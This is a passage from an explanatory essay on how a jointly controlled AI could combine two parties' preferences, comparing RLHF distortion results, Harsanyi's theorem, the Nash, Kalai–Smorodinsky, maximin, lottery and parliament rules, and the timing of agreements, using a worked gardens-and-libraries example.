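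The Borda count also depends on the list of options. With 300 gardens, 100 libraries and nothing built, Ada's and Ben's favourites have equal scores if we count indifference as half a vote. If Ada adds a fourth option with 299 gardens, her favourite beats it, because she prefers 300 gardens and Ben doesn't care. Her favourite's average score is now about 67%, compared with 58% for the libraries. Ada therefore wins by adding a slightly worse copy of her own favourite, whereas Ben won under equal variance by listing her favourite twice.

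Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average welfare such methods can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that the method may achieve only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose more reliably when the difference between two options is larger. A number $\beta$ measures how reliable the choices are. If $\beta$ is 10, for instance, people pick an option that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time. When each person makes only one comparison, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee with a large number of options is

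$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 5 when $\beta$ is 10.

The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and about 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 95.2% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special option, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits evenly overall. The special option is worth about five times as much on average as any other, but the pooled data can't be used to identify it.

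Standard RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Developers usually train a model to score well while staying close to its original behaviour. Suppose raters mostly compare options A and B with a third option, C, and rarely with each other. The scores may then put A and B in the wrong order. If the original model almost never produces C, training mainly chooses between A and B, so it depends on the comparison that the scores got wrong. In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

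Gölz and colleagues find that another method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, always achieves the lowest possible distortion in their setting. It looks for a mixture of outputs that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, on average, and it doesn't score each output. Its low distortion seems a good reason to prefer it when raters disagree, although these are worst-case results and don't measure how much welfare present models lose.

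The calculation also assumes a common scale. Because $\beta$ is the same for everyone, a person who chooses decisively counts as having stronger preferences than one who hesitates, even though some people are just more decisive than others. Better training methods can preserve more of the information in people's choices, but somebody still has to decide how to compare one person's preferences with another's.

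### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this approach is wrong to start from preferences. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and the preferences change with time and context. Even one person may hold values that have no common measure, such as loyalty to a friend and success in a career. If Ada can't put her own values on one scale, it is unlikely that anyone can put hers and Ben's on one. The researchers add that combined preferences may not match what is good for people or what they would find acceptable, and that a system based on them gives people reasons to lie.

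Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose many AI systems, each following standards suited to its role, such as medical assistant or tutor. The people with a stake in each system would negotiate its standards. People who disagree about what makes a good life can often agree on how a doctor should behave.

This is a good objection to treating pooled ratings as a measure of what humanity wants, but it is weaker when the parties have to divide something scarce. Even if Ada and Ben agreed that their AI should be honest, respect the law and treat both owners fairly, the AI would still need to know how many of the 100 units to use for gardens. They might negotiate a rule that each gets half, but Ada would want to know whether half is better for her than racing. She needs a utility function to make that comparison between an outcome and a gamble.

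Negotiated standards still require knowing what the parties prefer, but they make a common scale less important. Ada can check whether a proposal is better for her than no deal without knowing how strong Ben's preferences are. Some bargaining rules can even choose a complete agreement without comparing the strength of Ada's preferences with Ben's.

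## Choosing a rule that combines the values

Suppose Ada and Ben have been honest about what they want and know that the AI can turn each of its 100 units of resources into three gardens or one library. If they don't agree, nobody builds anything, so the no-deal outcome is worth zero to both. They still need a rule for choosing among the possible divisions. The rules that economists and philosophers have proposed give very different answers even in this simple case, from 300 gardens and no libraries to 75 of each.

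AI researchers already use several of these rules. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists methods for training AI when people's preferences conflict. Some maximise total welfare, some borrow from bargaining theory, and some are designed to avoid serving any one group badly.

### The weighted sum and Harsanyi's theorem

The most familiar rule multiplies each party's utility by a weight and adds up the results. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a version with equal weights to combine stakeholders' views on allocating donor hearts. Each stakeholder's preferences form a vector, with one number for each criterion. The method scales all the vectors to the same length and averages them. The paper notes that averaging requires a common scale, and that one could instead make each person's numbers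 add up to one. The choice of scale affects the result a little. If one person cares about a single criterion and another cares equally about that criterion and a second one, the first criterion gets about 2.4 times the weight of the second when the vectors have equal length, and three times when each person's numbers add up to one.

The best argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Applied to a joint AI, it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that:

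- each party's preferences over gambles fit a utility function;
- the AI's preferences over gambles also fit a utility function;
- whenever every party thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, the AI ranks them that way too.

It follows that the AI's utility function must have the form

$$U_{AI} = w_A U_A + w_B U_B + c,$$

where neither weight is negative and the constant $c$ makes no difference to any choice.

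The second assumption is the controversial one. Among other things, it requires what *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls independence. For example, if the AI prefers a garden to a library, it must also prefer a coin toss between a garden and a fountain to a coin toss between a library and a fountain.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers found several correct proofs. A graph explains much of why the result holds. The horizontal axis shows Ada's utility, the vertical axis shows Ben's, and each option open to the AI is a point. A gamble between two options lies on the straight line between their points, with a fair coin toss at the midpoint. Since the AI can use gambles, the points fill a region with no dents or holes.

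For any Pareto-optimal point in this region, no available point is better for both parties, so the region doesn't overlap with the area above and to the right of that point. If two shapes without dents don't overlap, a straight line can always separate them. This line passes through the Pareto-optimal point and never slopes upwards, and the whole region lies on or below it. For some pair of weights, $w_A U_A + w_B U_B$ is the same everywhere on the line and smaller everywhere below it. The Pareto-optimal point therefore has the highest weighted sum the AI can achieve.

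Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. If the parties agree on the probabilities, this is the same as maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function, which a single AI can do. This equivalence fails when their beliefs differ, which leads to Critch and Russell's result about shifting weights.

Harsanyi's theorem covers the AI's whole ranking, not just its favourite option. If both parties are indifferent between two gambles, the AI must be too, so its utility can depend only on theirs. Its utility for a gamble must also be the average of its utilities for the possible results, just as theirs is. Only a weighted sum of their utilities, plus a constant, meets both requirements.

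The theorem leaves open which weights the parties should use, as Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. For example, an AI that gives Ada a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of 0.001 satisfies every assumption. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a condition of impartiality, under which swapping two people's utilities makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This implies equal weights, but only if the utilities are already on a common scale.

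### Why a sum can give everything to one party

The plain sum gives 300 gardens and no libraries because, with constant returns, the best use of the first unit is also the best use of the hundredth. The parties can't fix this by adjusting the weights. Unless Ben's weight is exactly three times Ada's, one of them still gets everything. At exactly three times, an even split of the resources maximises the sum, as the geometric argument requires, but so does every other division. An AI with these weights would have no reason to prefer the even split, and a tiny error in the weights would give all the resources to one party.

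Diminishing returns remove the problem. If Ada's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of the numbers of gardens and libraries, maximizing the plain sum gives 225 gardens and 25 libraries. Weights of 1 for Ada and about 1.73 for Ben give 150 gardens and 50 libraries, and small changes to the weights change the result only slightly.

Maximizing the sum of utilities can also leave a party worse off than it would be without a deal, even on a carefully chosen common scale. In one of Treutlein's examples, two parties' utilities have equal variance, and each party gets 0 if they make no deal. The rule selects the option with the highest total, which gives one party −1 and the other 3. Treutlein therefore prefers to choose an agreement directly and work out afterwards which weights would lead to it.

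### The Nash rule

Nash's bargaining theory of 1950 gives one way to choose an agreement directly. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the parties' utilities without a deal, the rule maximises the product of their gains,

$$(U_A - d_A)(U_B - d_B),$$

among the options that leave neither party worse off than no deal. For Ada and Ben, this product is $3x(100-x)$, where $x$ is the number of units that go to gardens. It is largest when $x$ is 50, so the AI builds 150 gardens and 50 libraries. Counting shelves instead of libraries makes the product ten times as large for every division and doesn't change which one is best. This is how the rule avoids comparing the strength of Ada's preferences with Ben's.

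The Nash rule chooses the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. The product is zero if either party gains nothing, so the rule avoids such outcomes whenever both can gain. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) gives this protection as a reason for using the product, and calculates the best outcomes under both the Nash rule and the plain sum.

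Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The result must be Pareto-optimal. It must not depend on the units or zero points of the utilities. Parties in identical positions must get identical results. Removing options that the rule didn't choose must not change the result, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A model of haggling also supports the rule. In the model, the parties take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is a small chance that the talks collapse. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the agreement that rational parties reach approaches the one Nash's rule selects. Treutlein thinks the plausible axioms and the support from haggling models together make the rule a natural one to converge on for parties who have to agree on something.

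Critics usually object to the fourth axiom. Suppose a planning law now forbids more than 150 gardens. The Nash rule still gives 150 gardens and 50 libraries, since the law only removes options that the rule didn't choose. But Ada now gets the most she could have while Ben gets half of his maximum, so Ben might reasonably feel that Ada has given up nothing.

The Nash rule can also harm a party when new options appear. Suppose the best compromise gives Ada and Ben each 80% of the utility they would get from having everything, and then a new plan becomes available that gives Ada 100% and Ben 75%. The product of their utilities rises from 0.64 to 0.75, so the rule switches to the new plan. The switch may still be justified, because Ada gains 20 percentage points while Ben loses only 5.

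### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the highest utilities that Ada and Ben could get without making the other worse off than no deal, the rule chooses the Pareto-optimal point where

$$\frac{U_A - d_A}{M_A - d_A} = \frac{U_B - d_B}{M_B - d_B}.$$

In the original example, each party gets half of its maximum, which again means 150 gardens and 50 libraries. But the planning law now changes the result, because it lowers Ada's maximum to 150 gardens. Each party then gets two thirds of its maximum, or 100 gardens and about 67 libraries. When the architect finds the new plan, this rule keeps both parties at 80%.

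Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms but replaced the fourth with a monotonicity axiom. For two parties, this axiom implies that new options can't harm either of them if each party's best outcome stays the same. The rule's weakness is how much weight it gives to those best outcomes. No sensible deal would give Ada 300 gardens, but whether that outcome is possible affects how many she gets.

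The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives an odd result when two parties want the same thing. If Ada's sister joins and also wants gardens, the rule still divides the resources equally between gardens and libraries. The Nash rule now multiplies three gains, two of them from gardens, and gives 200 gardens and about 33 libraries. Treutlein thinks that the Nash result is right here and that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives too little to the two who share a goal. However, the Nash rule could also give Ada a reason to invite people who share her goal.

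A weighted version of the Nash rule lets the parties choose between these answers. It raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying the gains together. For example, the power could be one half for Ben and one quarter for each sister. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note that splitting one party's power between two identical parties doesn't change the result, so these powers give the same even division as before the sister joined. But the parties must agree on the powers, which brings back the dispute about whether each person or each goal should get an equal say.

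### Maximin

A rule that makes the smallest gain as large as possible, known as *maximin* or the egalitarian rule, maximises

$$\min(U_A - d_A,\; U_B - d_B).$$

If Ada and Ben measure their utilities by counting gardens and libraries, the AI uses 25 units for gardens and 75 for libraries, and builds 75 of each. The rule has an attractive kind of monotonicity, in that nobody loses if the AI becomes able to do more.

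Like the plain sum, maximin depends on the scale. If Ben counts shelves, the result changes to about 231 gardens and 23 libraries. Under zero-one scaling with no deal as the zero, maximin gives the same answer here as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Even with an agreed scale, an AI following maximin can use almost all its resources on the party whose goal is hardest to achieve. If one library took all 100 units, and a fraction of a library had the same fraction of its value, the AI would use 99.7 units on most of a library for Ben and the rest on one garden for Ada. Ada would give up about 299 gardens so that Ben could have slightly less than one library.

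### A lottery over whose goal to adopt

The parties could also draw lots and let the AI pursue the winner's goal. If Ada wins with probability $p$ and the loser gets nothing, the expected utilities are $pM_A$ and $(1-p)M_B$. An even lottery produces 150 gardens and 50 libraries on average, although the actual result is always 300 gardens or 100 libraries. The lottery doesn't require a common scale for the parties' utilities, and nobody has a reason to lie, since each party only has to name its favourite outcome.

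Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash rule gives the same expected utilities as the lottery when the parties choose between two options and gambles on them, and failing to reach a deal is as bad for each party as its less preferred option. With constant returns, Ada and Ben are in this position, because every mix of gardens and libraries lies on a straight line between 300 gardens and 100 libraries.

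With square-root utilities, the lottery does worse. Each party values it only as much as a guaranteed 25 units, the same as an even race for all the resources. Both would therefore prefer an equal split, so the lottery isn't Pareto-optimal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a similar case in which either party can have a utility of 1 while the other gets 0, or both can have 0.7. An even lottery between the two extremes gives each an expected utility of only 0.5.

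The winner could also do something terrible. Cederborg's objection to using such a lottery as a starting point for bargaining applies even more strongly to using it as the final decision.

### A parliament of delegates

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a *moral parliament* for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. The parties to a joint AI could set up a similar parliament, giving each party seats in proportion to its agreed influence.

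Under ordinary majority voting, a party with 51 of 100 seats could decide every question. Bostrom's version is meant to prevent this by having the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This lets a small faction trade its support on one question for another faction's help on a question that the small faction cares about more.

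Suppose Ada and Ben each have 50 delegates. If the delegates don't bargain, Ada and Ben effectively face an even lottery. With constant returns, no deal can make both of them better off than the lottery. With square-root utilities, both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 25 units, so their delegates should agree on one. But the parliament has no formula for deciding whether Ada gets 26 units, 74 or something in between, so the delegates would still need something like the Nash rule. Delegates could also make threats, just as the parties themselves could.

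In a more recent, related approach, one of the prompts in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instructs a language model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, and then simulate how the stakeholders would bargain for mutual benefit. The simulation includes people who are not present, so it could represent people whom real bargaining leaves out. But "mutual benefit" could mean a large total or a fair division, and a model that simulates Ada and Ben has to choose between these somehow.

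This table shows what each rule produces. The plain sum and maximin use counts of gardens and libraries, or the square roots of those counts.

| Rule | Constant returns | Square-root utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 300 gardens, 0 libraries | 225 gardens, 25 libraries |
| Nash | 150 gardens, 50 libraries | 150 gardens, 50 libraries |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 150 gardens, 50 libraries | 150 gardens, 50 libraries |
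| Maximin | 75 gardens, 75 libraries | 75 gardens, 75 libraries |
| Even lottery | 150 gardens, 50 libraries on average | The same average, but worth only a guaranteed 75 gardens and 25 libraries |
| Parliament with equal seats | 150 gardens, 50 libraries on average | Anything between 75 gardens with 75 libraries and 225 gardens with 25 libraries |

### Harsanyi's defenders and their critics

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about an AI that would serve all of humanity, argues that even readers who dislike adding up utilities should accept it, because any other method can lead the AI to make a choice that is bad for everyone.

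In an example of this from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny is equally confident in two moral theories and faces two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. One theory slightly favours killing one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The other slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing. If Jenny applies the Nash rule to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under each theory. If she applies it to both decisions together, she lets two die and donates to reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories.

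This is a strong argument against bargaining over one decision at a time, but it is much weaker if Ada and Ben apply the Nash rule once, to a complete plan for everything the AI will do. That plan will be Pareto-optimal, so it will maximise some weighted sum. The bargaining rule supplies the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. Each party's weight is one divided by its gain at the Nash point. However, nobody can list every decision a powerful AI will face, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that any narrower framing of the problem seems arbitrary.

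People who care about fairness between the parties object to the theorem's assumptions about the AI. Suppose the AI can build either a garden for Ada or a library for Ben, but not both, and each would add the same amount to the weighted sum. The AI would then be indifferent between building the garden and tossing a coin to decide. Many people would think the coin toss is better, because it gives Ben a chance. But an AI that prefers the toss to both certain results violates independence. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that such an AI would have trouble acting on the toss. If the coin came up for Ada, the AI would again face a choice between a certain garden and a new toss, and it would prefer to toss again. The AI could avoid this by taking into account that Ben has already had his chance, but then its preferences would depend on more than what it ends up building.

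Another objection is to Harsanyi's use of the theorem to argue for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen and others rejected this use, according to Mongin (1994) in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. A reader's comment on the online post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises their complaint that the theorem's utilities describe choices between gambles, and Harsanyi never established that they measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer a partial defence in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They start with a utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes and prove that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

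The word "weighted" is important because even this defence doesn't produce equal weights. Ada and Ben can largely ignore the dispute if they only want terms that both will sign. But it matters if Ada defends 300 gardens by claiming that they produce the most total well-being, because the theorem doesn't support that claim.

### Does the case against bargaining between moral views apply to people?

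Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study the Nash rule as a way for one person to act under moral uncertainty. Here the parties are moral theories, and the rule raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's confidence in it. The main alternative is to put the theories on a common scale and maximise expected moral value, which is a weighted sum.

One of their examples is James, who is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. With constant returns, James should give everything to one cause under the weighted sum (or be indifferent). Under the Nash rule, it can be best for him to divide the money in proportion to his confidence in each theory, which many people feel they should do. However, the rule ranks this no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like dividing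 their donations would accept the coin toss as equally good. They suspect that either returns aren't constant in such cases or people are mistaken to feel that they should split the money.

They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum, because of this example and the problem with separate decisions. But they think bargaining is somewhat better at resisting *fanaticism*, where someone acts on a theory they think is almost certainly false, because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

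Their conclusion applies only partly to Ada and Ben. Ada has constant returns, so she is indifferent between 150 gardens and an even chance of 300, and a rule that treats the two as equal just follows her preferences. Ben, unlike a moral theory, can also refuse to take part, and he has no reason to sign if a weighted sum gives him nothing. The problem with separate decisions does still apply, and is a good reason for the parties to bargain over as much as possible at once.

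### When the parties disagree about the rule

Ada will probably favour the plain sum, which gives her 300 gardens, and Ben will favour maximin, which gives him 75 libraries. Each can defend their rule with a respectable principle. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of conflict *normative disagreement*. It can prevent cooperation even between parties who want to be fair.

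Some proposals are easy to reject. Suppose one outcome gives two people payoffs of 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second has a lower total, is less equal, and is worse for whoever does worst. Stastny and colleagues observe that no impartial rule would choose it. A conflict is symmetric if swapping the parties' payoffs always gives another possible outcome. In such conflicts, impartial rules all select a fair coin toss between the parties' favourite outcomes, if the parties can arrange one. The difficult cases are asymmetric, like Ada and Ben's.

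To study such cases, Stastny and colleagues trained AI players separately and then paired them. One game was based on a couple who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. In the asymmetric version, one concert gives the higher total payoff, the other is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them maximises the Nash product. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, the separately trained players usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same principle of fairness and much worse if they had learned different ones. In a game about collecting coins, some players mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

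The researchers then gave players a set of acceptable principles and let them switch when they noticed that the other player was following a different one. Cooperation improved a lot, and failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. These were simple games between two players who knew each other's rewards, so real negotiations would presumably be harder.

Flexibility also has a disadvantage. A player who would accept either the highest total or a more equal result gets the more equal one whenever the other player accepts nothing else. If Ada would accept the plain sum or the Nash rule, and Ben would accept the Nash rule or maximin, they can settle on the Nash rule and build 150 gardens and 50 libraries. But if Ben expects Ada to give way, he can insist on maximin and try for 25 more libraries. If Ada likewise insists on the plain sum, they may build nothing.

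Stastny and colleagues suggest that future AI systems might reach agreement by discussing the axioms behind the rules. Ada and Ben could try this too, but they already know how many gardens and libraries they would lose under each axiom. They might find it easier to agree on a rule if they didn't yet know which of them it would favour.

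## Agreeing before the AI's efficiency at each goal is known

Suppose Ada and Ben sign their agreement before anyone knows how efficiently the AI will make gardens and libraries. They agree that two cases are equally likely. In the first, a unit of resources will make either 3 gardens or 1 library, as before. In the second, it will make either 1 garden or 3 libraries. The AI will still control 100 units. Ada and Ben still have constant returns, so each values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes.

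They are considering two plans. The first splits the units equally between gardens and libraries, however efficient the AI turns out to be at building each. The second tells the AI to build as many things as possible, counting one garden the same as one library, so all the units go to whichever takes fewer units to build.

| Plan | If gardens are cheap | If libraries are cheap | Average for each party |
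|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 150 gardens, 50 libraries | 50 gardens, 150 libraries | 100 |
| Largest total | 300 gardens, 0 libraries | 0 gardens, 300 libraries | 150 |

Both should sign the second plan, since 150 is better than 100. That plan is also better than an even race for control of the AI. The winner would get 300 or 100 of what they want, or 200 on average, so a 50% chance of winning is worth 100.

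One of them is still certain to regret signing. If gardens turn out to be cheap, Ben gets no libraries, whereas the equal split would have given him 50. The plan was good for him ex ante, so he made no mistake by signing.

The gain comes from a trade between two possible futures. Compared with the equal split, each party gets 50 less of what they want in the future where it takes many resources to produce, and 150 more in the future where it takes few. They can make this trade only while both futures are still possible. Once Ben knows that gardens take few resources to produce, he has no reason to hand over his half.

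### Why the date of the agreement matters

If Ada and Ben wait for the facts before applying the Nash rule, they split the units equally in either case. If they apply it in advance, they multiply their average gains. The equal split then scores 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the all-or-nothing plan scores 150 × 150 = 22,500, the highest score available. The rule therefore selects a different plan depending on when they apply it, even though neither person's values have changed.

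Several other rules behave the same way. The table gives each party's average result. Maximin and the plain sum use counts of gardens and libraries.

| Rule | Applied after the facts are known | Applied in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100 | 150 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 100 | 150 |
| Maximin | 75 | 150 |
| Even lottery for control of the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Sum with equal weights | 150 | 150 |

To see why the Nash rule changes its answer, let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be Ada's and Ben's gains if gardens are cheap, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ their gains if libraries are cheap. In advance, the rule maximises

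$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\cdot\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}.$$

Multiplying this out produces a term with $a_1 b_2$, Ada's gardens in one future times Ben's libraries in the other. Under the all-or-nothing plan, $a_1$ and $b_2$ are each 300. After the facts are known, only $a_1 b_1$ or $a_2 b_2$ is left, and both products are zero under that plan.

A sum with fixed weights has no such mixed terms. Its average value is

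$$\tfrac12\,(w_A a_1 + w_B b_1) + \tfrac12\,(w_A a_2 + w_B b_2).$$

The first bracket depends only on what the AI does if gardens are easy to make, and the second only on what it does if libraries are easy to make. The best plan therefore maximizes each bracket separately. An AI that waited for the facts and then used the same weights would act the same way. Changing the odds would change how much each bracket counts, but not the best action in either future.

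Whether an allocation is fair can depend on whether one judges it before or after the outcome is known. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) proves that an allocation's total welfare is the same whether one calculates it from average utilities in advance or averages the results afterwards. But in one of its examples, an allocation that is envy-free in advance (nobody would prefer someone else's share) has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free afterwards. Another allocation isn't envy-free in advance but has a 99% chance of being envy-free afterwards. Ada and Ben's all-or-nothing plan is an extreme case, because neither envies the other at signing but one of them certainly will later.

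The standard treatment of this problem is the economist Roger Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), which proves two theorems about rules for choosing among possible divisions of utility. The first concerns linear rules, which give each party the same average utility whether the parties apply them before or after they learn the facts. Any linear rule that always selects a Pareto-optimal result must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a sum of the parties' utilities with fixed weights. The even lottery in the table is also linear, but its result is not Pareto-optimal, since both parties could have had 150.

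Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with a weaker condition, concavity. A concave rule can give different results depending on whether people agree before or after the uncertainty is resolved, but nobody does worse on average by agreeing before. García Segarra and Ginés Vilar explain this as a preference for early agreement. If a concave rule also selects Pareto-optimal results and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

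The Nash rule is neither, and it meets the other two conditions, so there must be cases where it makes early agreement worse for someone. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, each unit can make either 1 garden or 1 library. In the other, the AI can't build libraries, so each unit can only make 1 garden. If the parties wait, Ada gets 50 or 100 gardens, an average of 75, and Ben gets 50 libraries or none, an average of 25. If they apply the Nash rule in advance, Ben gets every unit in the future where libraries are possible, to compensate him for getting nothing in the other, and they average 50 each. Ada would prefer to wait, and waiting loses nothing overall, since the two averages add up to 100 either way. Agreeing early is better for both parties only when both can gain by trading units in one future for units in the other.

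### Whether all-or-nothing can be fair

Many people would still feel that a plan that leaves Ben with nothing can't be fair. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2023) defends rules that can produce results like this. An arbitrator could be fair by giving people's interests equal consideration, even if the results are unequal. Peitler points to the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases.

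The comparison with arbitration is limited because a company that loses usually has other business to fall back on, whereas Ben may never get another chance to have libraries.

Peitler also thinks that a coin toss appeals to people partly because they care about the procedure. Someone may mind losing an item less after a public toss than after an arbitrator gives it to someone else. Ada and Ben's plan already has this advantage. The AI's unknown efficiency works as a fair coin that both can watch and that, the example assumes, neither can influence. If Ada were designing the AI, she could make it better at gardens, and Ben would have good reason to reject the plan.

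### One exchange rate for every case

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that parties who don't know which bargaining problem they will face should fix one exchange rate between their utilities. He says they should then maximise their total utility at that rate in every case and ignore fairness within each case.

In his example, two players can split a few euros, either 2 each or 1 for one and 3 for the other. Another option gives one particular player an aircraft carrier and the other nothing. If they bargain once they know who that player is, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives that player a 50% chance of the carrier and the other a 50% chance of €3. Before they know, each player therefore has only a 25% chance of getting the carrier. They would do much better to agree beforehand that whoever can have the carrier gets it, which gives each of them a 50% chance.

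The general result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, applied to complete plans. Every plan that is Pareto-optimal in advance maximises a weighted sum with the same weights in each possible future. Ada and Ben's equal split shows what goes wrong otherwise. When gardens are cheap, an equal split maximises a weighted sum only if one library counts as three gardens. When libraries are cheap, it does so only if one library counts as a third of a garden. As long as these rates differ, the parties can profit from a trade:

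- If gardens are cheap, Ben gives Ada one unit. She gains 3 gardens and he loses 1 library.
- If libraries are cheap, Ada gives Ben one unit. He gains 3 libraries and she loses 1 garden.

Since the two futures are equally likely, each party gains 1 on average. Repeating the trade until no units are left to exchange takes 50 rounds and raises both averages from 100 to 150.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select the 150–150 plan if the parties apply them once, in advance, to everything the AI might do. The rules lead to waste when the parties apply them separately in each case, but Armstrong goes too far in concluding from this that they are inferior under uncertainty. Similarly, Jenny did better in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example by bargaining over two decisions together.

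Armstrong also admits that the parties still have to bargain over the exchange rate, and suggests that they could use one of the standard rules to set it. Fixing a rate therefore moves all of the bargaining to the beginning, when the parties know least about who will benefit.

### When one party expects to lose

The exchange rate that both parties will accept depends on what they expect. Equal weights seemed natural when gardens and libraries were equally likely to be the easier good to produce. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben both think gardens are 90% likely to be easier. An AI with equal weights would then produce an average of 270 gardens for Ada and 30 libraries for Ben. The equal split and an even race would each produce an average of 140 gardens and 60 libraries, so Ben will refuse equal weights.

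The parties shouldn't settle for the equal split either. Suppose that if the AI can make gardens efficiently, Ada gets 60 units and Ben gets the rest, and that otherwise Ben gets everything. Ada then gets an average of 0.9 × 180 = 162 gardens and Ben gets an average of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 300 = 66 libraries, so both do better than under the equal split.

| Plan | Ada's units if gardens are cheap | Ada's units if libraries are cheap | Ada's average | Ben's average |
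|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 140 | 60 |
| Equal weights | 100 | 0 | 270 | 30 |
| The compromise above | 60 | 0 | 162 | 66 |
| Nash rule, in advance | 67 | 0 | 180 | 60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, in advance | 58 | 0 | 157.5 | 67.5 |

Both parties do better under a plan of this type than under the equal split if Ada's share when gardens take few resources is between about 52 and 67 units. If having no deal counts as worth zero to both, the Nash rule sets her share at the top of this range, which gives her the whole gain and leaves Ben exactly as well off as under the equal split. Ben would presumably argue for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, or ask that the Nash rule measure gains relative to the race.

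The last three plans in the table all fit Armstrong's result, with one library counting as three gardens. But that exchange rate doesn't determine which of them the AI should follow, because it leaves every division tied when gardens are easy to make, as in the original example. With constant returns, Ada and Ben therefore need to write the division into the agreement as well as the exchange rate.

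The odds can also shift while the parties are still talking. Ada prefers the original all-or-nothing plan to the equal split if the chance that gardens are cheap is above 25%, and Ben prefers it if that chance is below 75%. Both would therefore approve it between 25% and 75%, but if they learn something about the AI that moves the chance outside that range, one of them will reject it. They could still adjust the plan as they did for 90%, but the possible gain shrinks as the chance approaches 0% or 100%. At 90%, Ada can gain 40 gardens on average without making Ben worse off than under the equal split, while at 99% she can gain only 4.

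Economists disagree about whether parties will reach a deal before new information prevents it. In *Bargaining over Risky Assets*, the parties have a reason to agree early, because new information gradually makes some contracts unacceptable to one side and leaves less room for the parties to insure each other. Ginzburg (2024) is less optimistic. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* studies a committee of two factions that must both approve a project without knowing which of them it will benefit. They can delay approval to learn more, but they can agree only while they remain uncertain enough about who will benefit. The factions tend to learn too much, and a deadline often helps.

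The difference may arise partly because Ginzburg's committee considers a fixed project, whereas parties negotiating a contract can revise the terms to keep both sides interested. Negotiations over a joint AI could resemble either situation. If one laboratory has a complete proposal that the other can only accept or reject, both could benefit from a deadline before the first serious tests of the AI.

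### How diminishing returns change the plan

Diminishing returns make the plan less harsh. With square-root utilities and equal weights, the AI puts 75 units into the good it produces more efficiently and 25 into the other, just as it did when Ada and Ben knew its efficiency. The unlucky party still gets 25 gardens or libraries.

With these utilities, Ada values the 75–25 plan as much as a guaranteed 100 gardens, the equal split as much as 93, and the all-or-nothing plan as much as 75. Ben is in the same position with libraries. Adjusting the plan to the facts is still worthwhile, but the best adjustment is smaller and gains them much less.

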